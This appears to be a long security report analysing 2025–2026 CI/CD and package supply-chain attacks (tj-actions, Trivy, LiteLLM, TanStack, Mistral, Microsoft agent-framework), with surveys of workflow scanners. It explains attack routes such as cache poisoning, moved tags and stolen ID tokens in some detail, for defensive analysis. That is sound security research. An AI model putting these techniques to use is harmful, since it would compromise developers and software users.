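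The attacker took care to leave few traces. The branch in SpotBugs existed for one second. The malicious code for reviewdog was in a fork. GitHub lets a tag in the original repository point to a commit from a fork, so the code never appeared on any of reviewdog's own branches. According to Unit 42, GitHub does not record tag changes in the audit log of organisations on its free plan. In tj-actions, the attacker disguised a commit as the work of a dependency-update bot and added it to one of the bot's real pull requests, which the project merged automatically.

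### Coinbase, the first known target

Unit 42 found that one version of the malicious code looked specifically for `agentkit`, a framework from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets AI agents carry out blockchain transactions. `agentkit` had started using the tj-actions action only on 7 March. By then the attacker had held the first stolen token for three months, and may have been watching for a valuable project to adopt an action they could compromise.

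The attackers got as far as stealing a token with write access to Coinbase's repository. An outside researcher warned the company, and a maintainer deleted the workflow at 16:37 on 14 March, less than an hour and a half after the theft. Coinbase told Unit 42 that the attack had not damaged `agentkit` or any other Coinbase asset.

Twenty minutes after the deletion, the attacker moved every tag of `changed-files` to new code that copied credentials from the runner's memory and printed them in the job's log. Anyone can read that log if the repository is public. The security company StepSecurity noticed the same day. Unit 42 could not explain why someone would spend months on a quiet attack and then expose it. The attacker may have stopped caring about secrecy after losing Coinbase as a target, but this is a guess based on the timing.

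### Why 23,000 users produced 218 leaks

The figure of 23,000 is the number of repositories that used the action. The security company Endor Labs found that only 218 of them had leaked secrets, according to SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed*. Most of those secrets were temporary tokens that expire when the workflow run ends.

Much of the gap probably comes from timing. According to Wiz, the repository went offline at about 10:30 UTC on 15 March, about seventeen and a half hours after the attacker moved all the tags. A project leaked nothing if its workflow didn't run during those hours, it referred to a fixed commit from before the attack, or the job had no secrets to expose. Endor Labs presumably could not read the logs of private repositories, so its count of 218 may be a little low.

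Unit 42 also counted nearly 160,000 public repositories at the third level of projects depending on `reviewdog/action-setup`. This shows how far the attack could have spread, not how many projects ran the malicious code. The count of 218 is the better measure of damage, but a few leaks can still matter a great deal, since the attack got from SpotBugs to Coinbase with only three stolen tokens.

### Did the attack compromise any signatures?

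There appears to be no public report of anyone misusing an ID token or obtaining a Fulcio certificate through the tj-actions attack. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists access keys, personal access tokens, npm tokens and private RSA keys among the exposed secrets. RSA keys can be used to sign software or to log in to servers, and the alert does not specify what these were for. If any was a signing key, a stranger could have copied it from a public log and used it until the owner revoked it.

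An ID token written to a log will usually have expired before anyone reads it. But in any job with the `id-token: write` permission, the attacker's code could have used a token to sign a file before the job ended. The certificate would have named the victim's workflow, not tj-actions.

The Coinbase job came close to this situation. It ran with the `write-all` setting, which grants every permission, and that should include permission to request ID tokens. A certificate from that job would have named a workflow for updating the project's changelog, so a user who expected signatures from a release workflow would have rejected it. This check would not have protected a project that called `changed-files` inside its release workflow.

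Any certificate obtained this way would still be in Sigstore's public log. Nobody seems to have published a search of the log for those two days, so the lack of reports is only moderate evidence that it didn't happen.

### The Trivy compromise of March 2026

A year later, other attackers used moved tags against Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many pipelines run Trivy through an action called `trivy-action`, often in jobs that hold many secrets.

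Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February, when the attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow and took a privileged token. Aqua disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to move all seven tags of a companion action and 76 of the 77 tags of `trivy-action` (the same document also gives 75).

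The attackers copied the author, date and message of each tag's original commit into the forged commit that replaced it. A close look would have exposed the forgeries, because a commit dated 2021 had a parent from March 2026, and the forgeries lacked the signatures that GitHub had put on the originals. The altered action stole credentials before running the normal scan, so its users saw the output they expected. It remained available for about 12 hours.

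The attackers also got Trivy's own release automation to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* explains that the malicious source code never entered Trivy's repository. An impostor version of GitHub's standard checkout action inserted it during the build, so anyone who compiled Trivy from the repository got a clean program.

The malware carried a label attributing it to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua finds this attribution plausible because the tools match the group's earlier ones, but accepts that the label could be deliberately misleading.

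### How attackers published malicious LiteLLM packages

On 24 March 2026, TeamPCP published two credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling more than 100 language-model services through one interface. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reports that LiteLLM had been downloaded over 480 million times. In version 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded one part of the library. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

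Most accounts blame the Trivy compromise for the attack on LiteLLM. Boost Security searched LiteLLM's workflows and found that they didn't use `trivy-action`, so the moved tags were not the route. LiteLLM ran its tests on CircleCI, another CI service, where a job installed the newest Trivy from Aqua's package repository. JFrog concludes that this job ran a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief give the same explanation in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). In the logs that Boost Security could inspect, however, the job installed the clean version 0.69.3 in every sampled run between 19 and 24 March.

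Boost Security still considers Trivy the likely source, and suggests that a job or a developer fetched the malicious program from GitHub or as a container image. This explanation fits the evidence best, because the same group attacked both projects and LiteLLM was compromised five days after Trivy. However, nobody had identified the machine where the theft took place.

The type of credential the attackers used is better established than how they obtained it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the uploads to an exposed API token, and PyPI is in the best position to know which kind of credential it accepted. Dholakia and Jaff confirm that long-lived release credentials were stored in an environment shared by all the pipeline's steps. The AI testing company Giskard (2026) criticises the pipeline for giving Trivy and other tools access to every secret, including the PyPI token. The job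 that ran Trivy held more than 230 secrets.

Two of those 230 were ID tokens from CircleCI. No report describes the attackers using them, and Fulcio would have rejected them unless their audience was Sigstore.

The malicious LiteLLM versions almost certainly had no attestations. The attackers uploaded them directly to PyPI, without a matching GitHub release, and PyPI ties its attestations to trusted publishing, which LiteLLM adopted only afterwards. Users could not have taken a missing attestation as a warning, because LiteLLM's genuine releases had none either. At Ultralytics, the second pair of malicious versions stood out because they lacked the attestations that previous releases had.

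LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, whereas PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counted over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable, because PyPI carried out the quarantine itself. Boost Security also reports that the package was still available at 12:49, when the attackers used the chief executive's GitHub account to close a public warning about it.

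### LiteLLM's second compromise

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes trusted publishing for PyPI, a separate repository for releases, and signatures on Docker images. These measures addressed the weaknesses TeamPCP had exploited, but on 21 October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version, 1.107.0, through the new pipeline.

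No shared action was involved. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, begins with a configuration file that somebody had put in a public repository in May. It contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Staff removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. The rest happened in October:

1. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the agent system, which held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The agents needed it to open pull requests, but it gave full control of every repository.
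2. The attacker pushed workflows to internal repositories to collect more secrets, and obtained the tokens of two engineers.
3. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release repository build from a malicious source. Nobody approved it, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change directly.
4. One stolen identity started the release and another approved it.

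A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers approve a release. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads of the LiteLLM release, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). PyPI froze the release after an hour and 43 minutes.

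LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. At the time, the company signed its Docker images with a stored key. The attacker did not need to copy that key, because the pipeline signed the images as it would any release. LiteLLM replaced the key two days later and switched to keyless signing in mid-November. Keyless signing would not stop an attacker with the same control of the release repository.

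### OpenAI's macOS signing certificate

A week after the first LiteLLM attack, a malicious version of axios, a popular JavaScript library for making web requests, ran in a job that had access to one of OpenAI's long-lived signing keys. According to The Hacker News (2026), attackers had hijacked a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions, and Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069.

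OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that a GitHub Actions workflow downloaded and ran one of these versions on 31 March. OpenAI used the workflow in signing its macOS applications, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex. The workflow had access to the signing certificate and the credentials for notarization, an Apple check that macOS requires by default before opening a downloaded application. OpenAI blames the workflow's use of a movable tag to call an action, and the lack of a minimum age for new packages.

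OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. It found no misuse and no changes to its published software. It nevertheless treated the certificate as stolen, and replacing it took several weeks:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The malicious package runs in the signing workflow |
| 10 April | OpenAI announces the exposure; new versions with a new certificate are already available |
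| 8 May | Date set for full revocation of the old certificate, 38 days after the exposure |

OpenAI delayed revoking the certificate to give its users time to update, because revocation would make macOS block new downloads and first launches of applications signed with it. In the meantime, it had stopped further notarization under the old certificate, so macOS would block any new application a thief signed with it unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI could also review every past notarization for anything unexpected, much as a publisher can search Sigstore's log.

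No central authority can revoke a signing key for model weights the way Apple can for apps, so a publisher that lost control of a long-lived key would have to persuade its users one by one to stop accepting it.

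## Malicious releases of 2026 that carried valid signatures

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), this took six minutes. The attacker was an outsider and did not need a stolen password or npm token. Every malicious version came from TanStack's own release workflow and carried a valid provenance attestation.

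Malware in the packages then spread to other publishers, including Mistral AI and Guardrails AI. Later in the year, attackers published malicious versions of more packages, among them Microsoft's toolkit for AI agents. Some of these later releases also had valid attestations, but at least one almost certainly had none. All of the releases were software packages, not model weights.

### From a pull request to 84 malicious versions

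The attacker combined the three techniques that Khan and other researchers had demonstrated: running an outsider's code with the project's privileges, poisoning the cache and reading credentials from the runner's memory. Tanner Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), which TanStack published the same day, gives the sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May, 17:16 | The attacker forks TanStack's router repository and gives the fork an unrelated name, which hides it from searches for forks |
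| 10 May, 23:29 | The attacker adds a script of about 30,000 lines to the fork, under the invented author name "claude" |
| 11 May, about 10:49 | The attacker opens a pull request that claims to simplify the build |
| 11 May, 11:11 | The script enters the pull request, and a TanStack workflow runs it |
| 11 May, 11:29 | The workflow's job saves a poisoned cache entry of 1.1 GB |
| 11 May, 11:31 | The attacker replaces the proposal with TanStack's own current code, closes it and deletes the branch |
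| 11 May, 19:15 and 19:16 | A maintainer merges two unrelated fixes, and each merge starts the release workflow |
| 11 May, 19:20:39 | The first set of malicious versions reaches npm |
| 11 May, 19:26:14 | The second set reaches npm |

GitHub can hold back workflows for a first-time contributor until a maintainer approves them. One of TanStack's workflows was held this way and never approved. But the workflow that measured each pull request's effect on package size ran on `pull_request_target`, which skips this step. Its author had seen part of the danger and split the work into two jobs, commenting that the one handling outsiders' code should stay untrusted and read-only. As in Khan's demonstrations, the read-only setting did not apply to the cache.

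By 11:31 the pull request showed no changed files, and the poisoned entry sat in the cache for almost eight hours. The maintainer then merged two genuine fixes. The release jobs restored the cache and ran the attacker's programs during the build, which broke the project's tests. The workflow therefore skipped its publishing step, but the job had permission to request ID tokens for trusted publishing, so the attacker's code could use one to upload its own packages directly to npm. GitHub marked both runs as failed, the first eight seconds after its uploads and the second six seconds after.

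The attacker's code ran inside the publishing workflow's job, although the attacker never changed the workflow file. Linsley writes that the workflow itself "was not compromised", which is true of the file.

The post-mortem gives two accounts of how the malware got the token. In the analysis of causes, the malware read the token from the runner's memory with a script copied from the tj-actions attack. In the timeline, it requested a token through the job's own permission. Either method would have worked, because any code in a job with that permission can request a token. Linsley considers all three weaknesses necessary for the attack, but access to the runner's memory probably wasn't, since blocking it would not have stopped the attack on TanStack.

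On the day of the attack, Linsley still listed as an open question whether the size-measuring workflow had called GitHub's standard cache action. GitLab's advisory database and SLSA give the same three-part explanation, but SLSA names TanStack's post-mortem as a primary source, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The cache entry is better evidence because the outsider's job saved it after running the script, under the exact key that the release workflow would compute.

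### How quickly anyone noticed

TanStack had no alerts for its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. The post-mortem's summary credits ashishkurmi, a researcher at the security company StepSecurity, with detecting it within 20 minutes. According to its timeline, another researcher, carlini, reported the attack on GitHub at about 19:50, listing 14 of the 42 packages. This was about 29 minutes after the first uploads and 24 minutes after the second. Both accounts could be right if ashishkurmi noticed the attack slightly earlier, but the post-mortem doesn't include the time of that detection. An alarm within 20 to 30 minutes fits the evidence.

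Removing the packages took longer. npm does not let publishers withdraw a package that others depend on, and nearly all the affected packages had dependents. The team could mark the malicious versions as deprecated, which warns people who install them, but had to ask npm to take the files down. Linsley estimates that the withdrawal policy adds hours during which people can still install the malware.

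He also thinks it was lucky that the tests failed. If they had passed, the normal publishing step would have released cleaner-looking packages, and the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

The malware ran during installation. It collected cloud credentials, GitHub and npm tokens, and the keys developers use to log in to servers, then sent them out through a messaging app's encrypted file service. It also looked up the other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware.

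### Did the attack defeat SLSA Level 3?

Several reports, including Cybersecurity Help's *Hundreds of npm and PyPI packages compromised in new Shai-Hulud attack*, said the attackers had obtained valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3, which requires a platform to stop builds from influencing one another. If these reports were right, SLSA's highest build level would have failed against a combination of published techniques.

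SLSA agrees that the attestations were valid but disputes their reported level, because npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require isolation. The attack broke all three of Level 3's isolation rules, including the ban on cache poisoning, and SLSA concludes that a Level 3 platform would have blocked that route.

Neither side disputes that the attestations named the right repository, the right workflow, the main branch and a GitHub-hosted runner. SLSA calls them "indistinguishable" from those on genuine packages. Users who required the expected builder or enforced a strict branch rule would still have accepted the malware, though the branch rule would have caught the attack on Red Hat.

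The reports were therefore right about the practical effect but wrong about the level. Their mistake makes moving from Level 2 to Level 3 seem pointless, even though Level 3's rule about caches is meant to prevent this attack.

SLSA's argument is correct, but partly by definition, because no platform that allows cache poisoning qualifies as Level 3. TanStack could not have solved the problem just by aiming for a higher level. On GitHub, projects usually reach Level 3 with a shared reusable workflow, which would have helped only if it had ignored the repository's shared cache. Users would also have had to know which level their expected builder met, and the news coverage shows how easily people get this wrong.

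Level 3's rule about secrets would have had a narrower effect. If the attacker's code could not have reached an ID token, this attack would have published nothing, because the workflow had already skipped its own publishing step. But malware that passed the tests could have altered the package and let the platform sign and publish it. The project could have stopped that version only by keeping the poisoned files out of the build.

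#### What could have flagged the releases

SLSA points out that both runs failed yet still published packages. A monitor for that combination could have raised an alarm within seconds of the first run's end, about five minutes before the second set of uploads and almost half an hour before carlini's report. SLSA thinks this could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, since outsiders raised the alarm fairly quickly and the publisher would still have had to wait for npm to remove the files. An attacker could also avoid the monitor by not breaking the tests.

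Linsley wanted a way to detect releases from an unexpected step of a workflow. Fulcio's certificates don't currently allow this because they record neither the job nor the step within it.

A stricter source code check would not have helped TanStack either. SLSA has a separate set of requirements, the Source Track, for recording whether a change was reviewed and which accounts took part. The two merged fixes were genuine, so good records of them would have changed nothing. The same records could have exposed the Red Hat releases, which came from an unreviewed branch.

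Independent rebuilding is more promising. Another organisation builds the package from the same source code on its own machines, which do not have the poisoned cache. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same file, the malware shows up as a difference between the two results. This works even if the attacker passes every test and uses the normal publishing step. It would not detect malicious code in the source, because both builds would include it.

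The SLSA project has an interest in defending its own framework, but it acknowledges that the original mistake, running an outsider's code on `pull_request_target`, falls outside the framework's scope. It also fairly defends Level 2 on the grounds that someone who uploads an impostor package from another repository can't get provenance that names the real repository.

### How the malware reached other publishers

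Researchers call the wider campaign Mini Shai-Hulud. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages, while SafeDep counts over 400 malicious npm versions and at least two PyPI packages. The totals are compatible because one package could have several malicious versions. Cybersecurity Help reports that researchers blame TeamPCP, the group linked to the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks.

Cybersecurity Help also describes the campaign as a whole as using stolen ID tokens to publish through legitimate release pipelines. That describes TanStack well, but the evidence for other victims varies:

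| Release | Date (2026) | How the attacker got in | Credential used to publish | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack, npm | 11 May | An outsider's pull request and a poisoned cache | ID token from the release job | Valid |
| Mistral AI, npm | 11 May | A developer's device | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mistral AI, PyPI | 12 May | A developer's device | Unclear, but not an ID token from the release workflow | Almost certainly none |
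| Guardrails AI | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AntV packages, npm | 19 May | A maintainer's account | Unclear | Sigstore badges on 42 of 323 packages |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen, npm | 28 August | Unclear | Unclear | Valid |
| GHAPPIER campaign, npm | September | Unclear | Probably an ID token | Valid |
| Microsoft's `agent-framework`, PyPI | 17 November | Unclear | Unclear, possibly a PyPI token | Probably none |

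The malware also harmed companies without publishing anything in their name. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes an intrusion into the monitoring software company's GitHub environment. The company found no evidence that the intruders had accessed its customers' production systems. It had missed a credential when replacing those at risk, as Aqua Security did after the first Trivy break-in.

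### Mistral AI and Guardrails AI

Mistral AI, a French company known for its open-weight models, also publishes software libraries for calling its models over the internet. Malicious versions of three of Mistral's npm packages appeared on the evening of 11 May, less than three and a half hours after the first TanStack uploads. A malicious version of Mistral's Python package followed after midnight.

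Mistral (2026) traced the attack to a developer's device and reported no effect on its infrastructure. The device had presumably run one of the infected TanStack packages. GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026) also attributes the npm releases to an automated worm and a developer's device. The attack did not require Mistral to have the same workflow flaw as TanStack, because malware on a developer's computer can steal any credentials it finds there.

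The malware in all nine npm versions could not run because their installation script mistakenly pointed to a file that did not exist. These versions remained available for about three hours. The malware in the Python version, 2.4.6, did work. When a program on Linux imported the library, the library downloaded a second program that collected credentials in the background. JFrog notes that the npm malware carried its main code inside the package instead of downloading it.

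According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), the malicious Python release, version 2.4.6, bypassed the trusted publishing that Mistral normally used, and Mistral's repository had no tag, commit or workflow run for it. The release therefore almost certainly had no attestation. Mistral's advisory does not name the credential used for the upload. Either a PyPI token on the developer's device or access to the developer's PyPI account would fit the facts.

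As with the second pair of malicious releases at Ultralytics, the missing attestation would have been a warning if Mistral's earlier releases had attestations.

The credential behind Mistral's npm releases is harder to infer. The attacker could have used a stolen npm token to upload the packages directly, without provenance, or a stolen GitHub credential to follow the method seen at Red Hat, where a temporary branch produced genuine attestations. A developer's device was involved, which is consistent with both possibilities.

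Guardrails AI makes an open-source library for checking the inputs and outputs of language models. SafeDep lists its package among the campaign's targets, and Cybersecurity Help also names the company. This is good evidence that the campaign reached Guardrails AI, but it does not show how the attacker got in, which credential published the package or whether the package had an attestation. Mistral's case shows that these details may not match TanStack's.

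### Later npm releases with valid provenance

On 19 May an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages from AntV, a family of charting tools. The security training organisation SANS reports that 42 of the packages displayed "fake Sigstore verification badges" on npm. "Fake" might mean that the badges did not reflect a real signature, or that the attacker had obtained real signatures for malicious files.

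Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of a tool that generates code for web applications, all with valid provenance. Installing only packages with valid provenance would not have protected users from any of them.

In September the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to another compromised npm package. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this package had valid provenance from trusted publishing. The attacker therefore probably published with an ID token from the workflow the project had registered with npm, not a stored npm token.

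Valid provenance narrows down which credential was used much better than how the attacker got in. An outsider who poisons a cache, a thief with a developer's GitHub account and someone who alters a shared action can all get a genuine attestation from the same workflow. The branch and commit in the certificate may help tell them apart. At Red Hat, the strange branch name pointed to the stolen account, whereas TanStack's attestations looked normal and investigators had to find the old cache entry.

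### Microsoft's agent-framework

On 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. The package had about 41,000 downloads a week. Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08.

The two releases belong to one incident. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), citing the security company OX Security, reports that the clean version 1.26.0 was back in place before the attacker uploaded a second malicious version. The first cleanup had left the attacker able to publish, as had also happened at Ultralytics. Both malicious versions were gone by about 21:30.

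At Wiz, Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, found several signs that version 1.26.1 came from outside the normal release process:

- Microsoft's repository had no tag or release for the version, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code.
- Genuine releases include a source archive as well as the installable package, but this one had only the installable package.
- Genuine releases appear together with a matching version of a companion package, and this one still relied on the previous version.

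Read suggests that the attacker may have built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI, in which case it would have had no attestation. The evidence for this is weaker than in Mistral's case, where GitLab also reports that no release workflow had run. The attackers at Red Hat left no tag and nothing in the main branch either, yet they published through a real workflow.

According to KBY Technologies, Microsoft had not said publicly by 22 November how the attacker was able to publish. The Register, a technology news site, had suggested that someone had gained access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, but nobody had confirmed this. An intruder with that access could have used trusted publishing if the project had set it up, and the malicious versions could then have had valid attestations. Earlier in 2026 an attacker had used a stolen PyPI token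 to compromise another Microsoft package, durabletask. Wiz has not linked the two incidents.

To obtain more identities for the attacker to use, the malware collected cloud credentials, GitHub credentials and Hugging Face tokens. It ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never imported the toolkit. Version 1.26.2 also requested ID tokens in GitHub jobs that allowed this. Those tokens were addressed to Microsoft's cloud services, but the malware could just as easily have requested one addressed to Sigstore.

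The attacker collected the stolen data through the free version of a public web service, as the Ultralytics attacker had. Read found that the service had captured at most 50 requests, which limits the number of victims whose data the attacker received, though a single request could contain working credentials for several systems.

### Has an intruder signed model weights?

No intruder signed model weights in these cases or in the attacks on Red Hat, Ultralytics, Trivy and LiteLLM. The malicious Mistral releases were libraries for calling its models, and Mistral's advisory reports no tampering with the models. Intruders have obtained valid signatures for malicious packages, including packages from AI publishers, but these cases don't show whether anyone has done the same with weights.

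An attack on weights could also go unnoticed for much longer than these attacks did. For now, an attacker who replaces weights may not bother to sign them, because few users check model signatures.

To repeat the TanStack attack with model weights, an intruder would also need permission to upload to a model hub, for instance from a Hugging Face token like those the `agent-framework` malware collected. On npm, code in the release job could use ID tokens both to upload a package and to obtain its attestation. An ID token addressed to Sigstore lets an intruder sign altered weights but not upload them to a hub.

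Keeping the hub token separate from the signing identity gives a publisher some protection. A thief with only the token could replace the weights but could not sign them in the publisher's name, so a user who verified them would notice. An intruder with only the signing identity could produce a valid signature but would need another way to get the files to users. If the publisher signs and uploads in the same job, an intruder who gets into that job can sign replacement weights and upload them.

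## Incident surveys, measurements and interviews

Attackers have compromised publishers through expired domains, poisoned caches, moved tags and forgotten tokens. Individual cases can't show how common each route is, so researchers have tallied past incidents, scanned workflow files, counted signatures and interviewed developers. Almost all of this work concerns software packages. For AI models, the only published count of signatures on a public hub appears to date from 2023, and it covers an older kind of signature.

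### How attackers first got in

Filippo Valsorda's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) tallies the root causes of compromises in software that other programs depend on. Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer, collected every case he could find from those two years, excluding packages that were malicious from the start, flaws in package managers and attacks on standalone applications. For each of the 18 entries, he looked for how the attacker first gained unauthorised access, rather than what they did with it.

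| How the attacker first got in | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 5 | The npm packages debug and chalk; num2words on PyPI |
| A workflow that runs with the project's privileges when an outsider triggers it | 5 | Ultralytics; the SpotBugs chain that led to tj-actions |
| A stolen or exposed long-lived credential | 2 confirmed, 3 presumed | The Shai-Hulud worm |
| Somebody handed control to the attacker | 2 | XZ Utils, a compression tool |
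| An expired domain or an abandoned username | 1 | MavenGate, which affected Java packages |

Phishing and unsafe triggers tie for first place with five entries each, but the order could easily change. If all three presumed thefts were real, stolen credentials would also reach five. Unsafe triggers got their fifth entry in April 2026, when Valsorda moved the SpotBugs chain there after first classing it as a handover of control. He also doesn't know whether one of the phishing campaigns, aimed at users of Rust's package registry, fooled anyone. The tally is good evidence that attackers have used the top three routes repeatedly, but it doesn't reliably show which is the most common.

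### What the tally implies for keyless publishing

Long-lived credentials may have played a part in 10 of the 18 entries, more than the table shows, because the attacker went on to steal one in all five workflow cases. At Ultralytics and at Nx, a build tool, the stolen credential was a registry's upload token, which trusted publishing makes unnecessary. In the other three cases it was a GitHub access token. Valsorda considers GitHub access tokens harder to get rid of, because projects use them for tasks that a workflow's own permissions don't cover.

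Keyless publishing would therefore have removed the tokens that attackers often steal, but it would not have kept attackers out of the build pipeline. All five workflow cases began with an outsider running code in a privileged job. An intruder who finds no token there can still try to reach the release job and use its identity, as the Ultralytics attacker did in the first phase and the TanStack attacker did later.

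A stolen registry login doesn't let an attacker sign through Sigstore, but phishing could also compromise the Google, Microsoft or GitHub account a maintainer uses to sign. The maintainer of the npm packages debug and chalk was phished despite using two-factor authentication with one-time codes.

None of the 18 entries mentions a stolen signing key. This is weak evidence that keys are safe, because probably few of these projects signed anything with one. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), only 0.2% of the files published on PyPI in 2023 had a signature.

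The way Valsorda chose and counted cases could also mislead:

- He relied on public reports, which he complains usually describe the malware at length and the entry point briefly. Routes that leave clear traces, such as a phishing e-mail or a public pull request, are probably easier to confirm.
- Each campaign counts once, so a worm that spread from publisher to publisher has the same weight as one hijacked package.
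- The survey ends before the attacks of 2026 on TanStack and Red Hat, in which intruders published with ID tokens.
- There is no denominator. If far more projects stored tokens than used trusted publishing in those years, token thefts would outnumber the rest even if both methods were equally easy to abuse.

### Risky settings in deployed workflows

Scans of workflow files give a rough idea of how many projects an attacker could target. Two early examples, both from USENIX Security, are *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (2022) and *ARGUS* (2023). *ARGUS* introduced a tool that traces how untrusted data moves through workflows and actions. *Granite* (2025), which proposes giving each step of a job its own permissions, cites both papers. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) reported that 71.2% of workflows did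 not state which permissions they needed, in line with the 2022 paper.

Most of the recent scans use zizmor, a free program that reads workflow files without running them and flags risky patterns. In May 2026, a zizmor scan covered about 152,000 GitHub repositories that belong to PyPI packages and contain workflows. Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, ran nine scanners on 2,722 workflows from popular repositories of nine large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. They also labelled 54 of the workflows by hand.

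| Weakness | Repositories of PyPI packages (zizmor) | Large companies' workflows (zizmor) | Large companies' workflows (54 labelled by hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe trigger | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| Action not fixed to a commit | 56% | 35% | 83% |
| Excessive permissions | 67% | 38% | 57% |

The first column counts repositories and the others count individual workflows, so the columns are not strictly comparable. The hand-labelled workflows are also not a random sample, because Fares and colleagues picked them to cover many kinds of workflow. Still, all three columns show few unsafe triggers and many unpinned actions and loose permissions.

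Valsorda's tally shows almost the reverse pattern. Unsafe triggers were the root cause of 5 of the 18 compromises, while loose permissions contributed to two and movable tags to one, neither as a root cause. This is probably because an unsafe trigger gives an outsider direct access, whereas an unpinned action is harmless until someone compromises that action. When that happens, as with tj-actions, thousands of projects are exposed at once, so a single entry in the tally can represent a large risk.

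The figures for excessive permissions overstate the danger to keyless signing. Most of them count workflows that don't state their permissions, but a job can request an ID token only if the workflow explicitly allows it. Excessive permissions still matter indirectly, since an intruder who can write to the repository may be able to change the signing workflow.

#### From a flagged pattern to a usable attack

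The scan of PyPI packages also searched for projects that an attacker could exploit. About 21,000 repositories had a workflow that inserted outside data into a command, the kind of flaw that let the attacker into Ultralytics. In 1,396 of them, an outsider controlled the inserted text. Ninety-nine of those used triggers that always give the job access to secrets, and only ten had both a token with write access and a stored PyPI credential in that same job.

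In 1,348 repositories, zizmor flagged both an unsafe trigger and a privileged job that restored a shared cache. This combination is closer to the attacks on Ultralytics and TanStack. The flagged repositories are under 1% of the total, but an attacker needs only one. GitHub's change to the cache in June 2026 has since limited this method of attack.

These numbers are still upper bounds, because a scanner that reads only workflow files can't check the project's settings on GitHub. For example, zizmor would flag a project's workflow even if those settings require a named person to approve each release.

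### How often the scanners are wrong

The two studies that checked zizmor by hand reached very different results. In *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 200 workflow files and found that 96.8% of zizmor's warnings were correct and that it missed under 1% of the weaknesses. Fares and colleagues found that 23% of its warnings were correct across seven kinds of weakness, and that it missed 41% of the real weaknesses.

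Several differences in method could explain part of this gap:

- Ma and colleagues judged each of zizmor's warnings and then looked for anything it had missed. Fares's team labelled the workflows separately and then compared its own counts with the scanner's. Reviewers who start from a tool's output may be more inclined to agree with it.
- The 23% leaves out unpinned actions. On those, zizmor made no false reports but found only 14% of the cases that the team had labelled.
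- Ma's team used a newer version of the program.

The two teams may also have defined errors differently. A warning can describe a file's contents accurately and still be wrong about the danger. The lower figure is probably better for estimating how many projects an attacker could exploit, although it comes from only 54 files. Crashes are a much smaller problem. Trail of Bits, a security company, reports in *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* that the program crashed on 45 of 41,253 workflows and that the company then helped fix several of the bugs.

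Survey results depend heavily on what the scanner counts as unsafe, not only on its accuracy. On the same 2,722 workflows, one scanner flagged 1,600 for excessive permissions and another flagged 24. For unsafe triggers, zizmor flagged 184 workflows (7%) because it reports every trigger of this kind, while semgrep flagged 10 because it looks for workflows that also fetch the outsider's code.

### Fixes that never reach older branches

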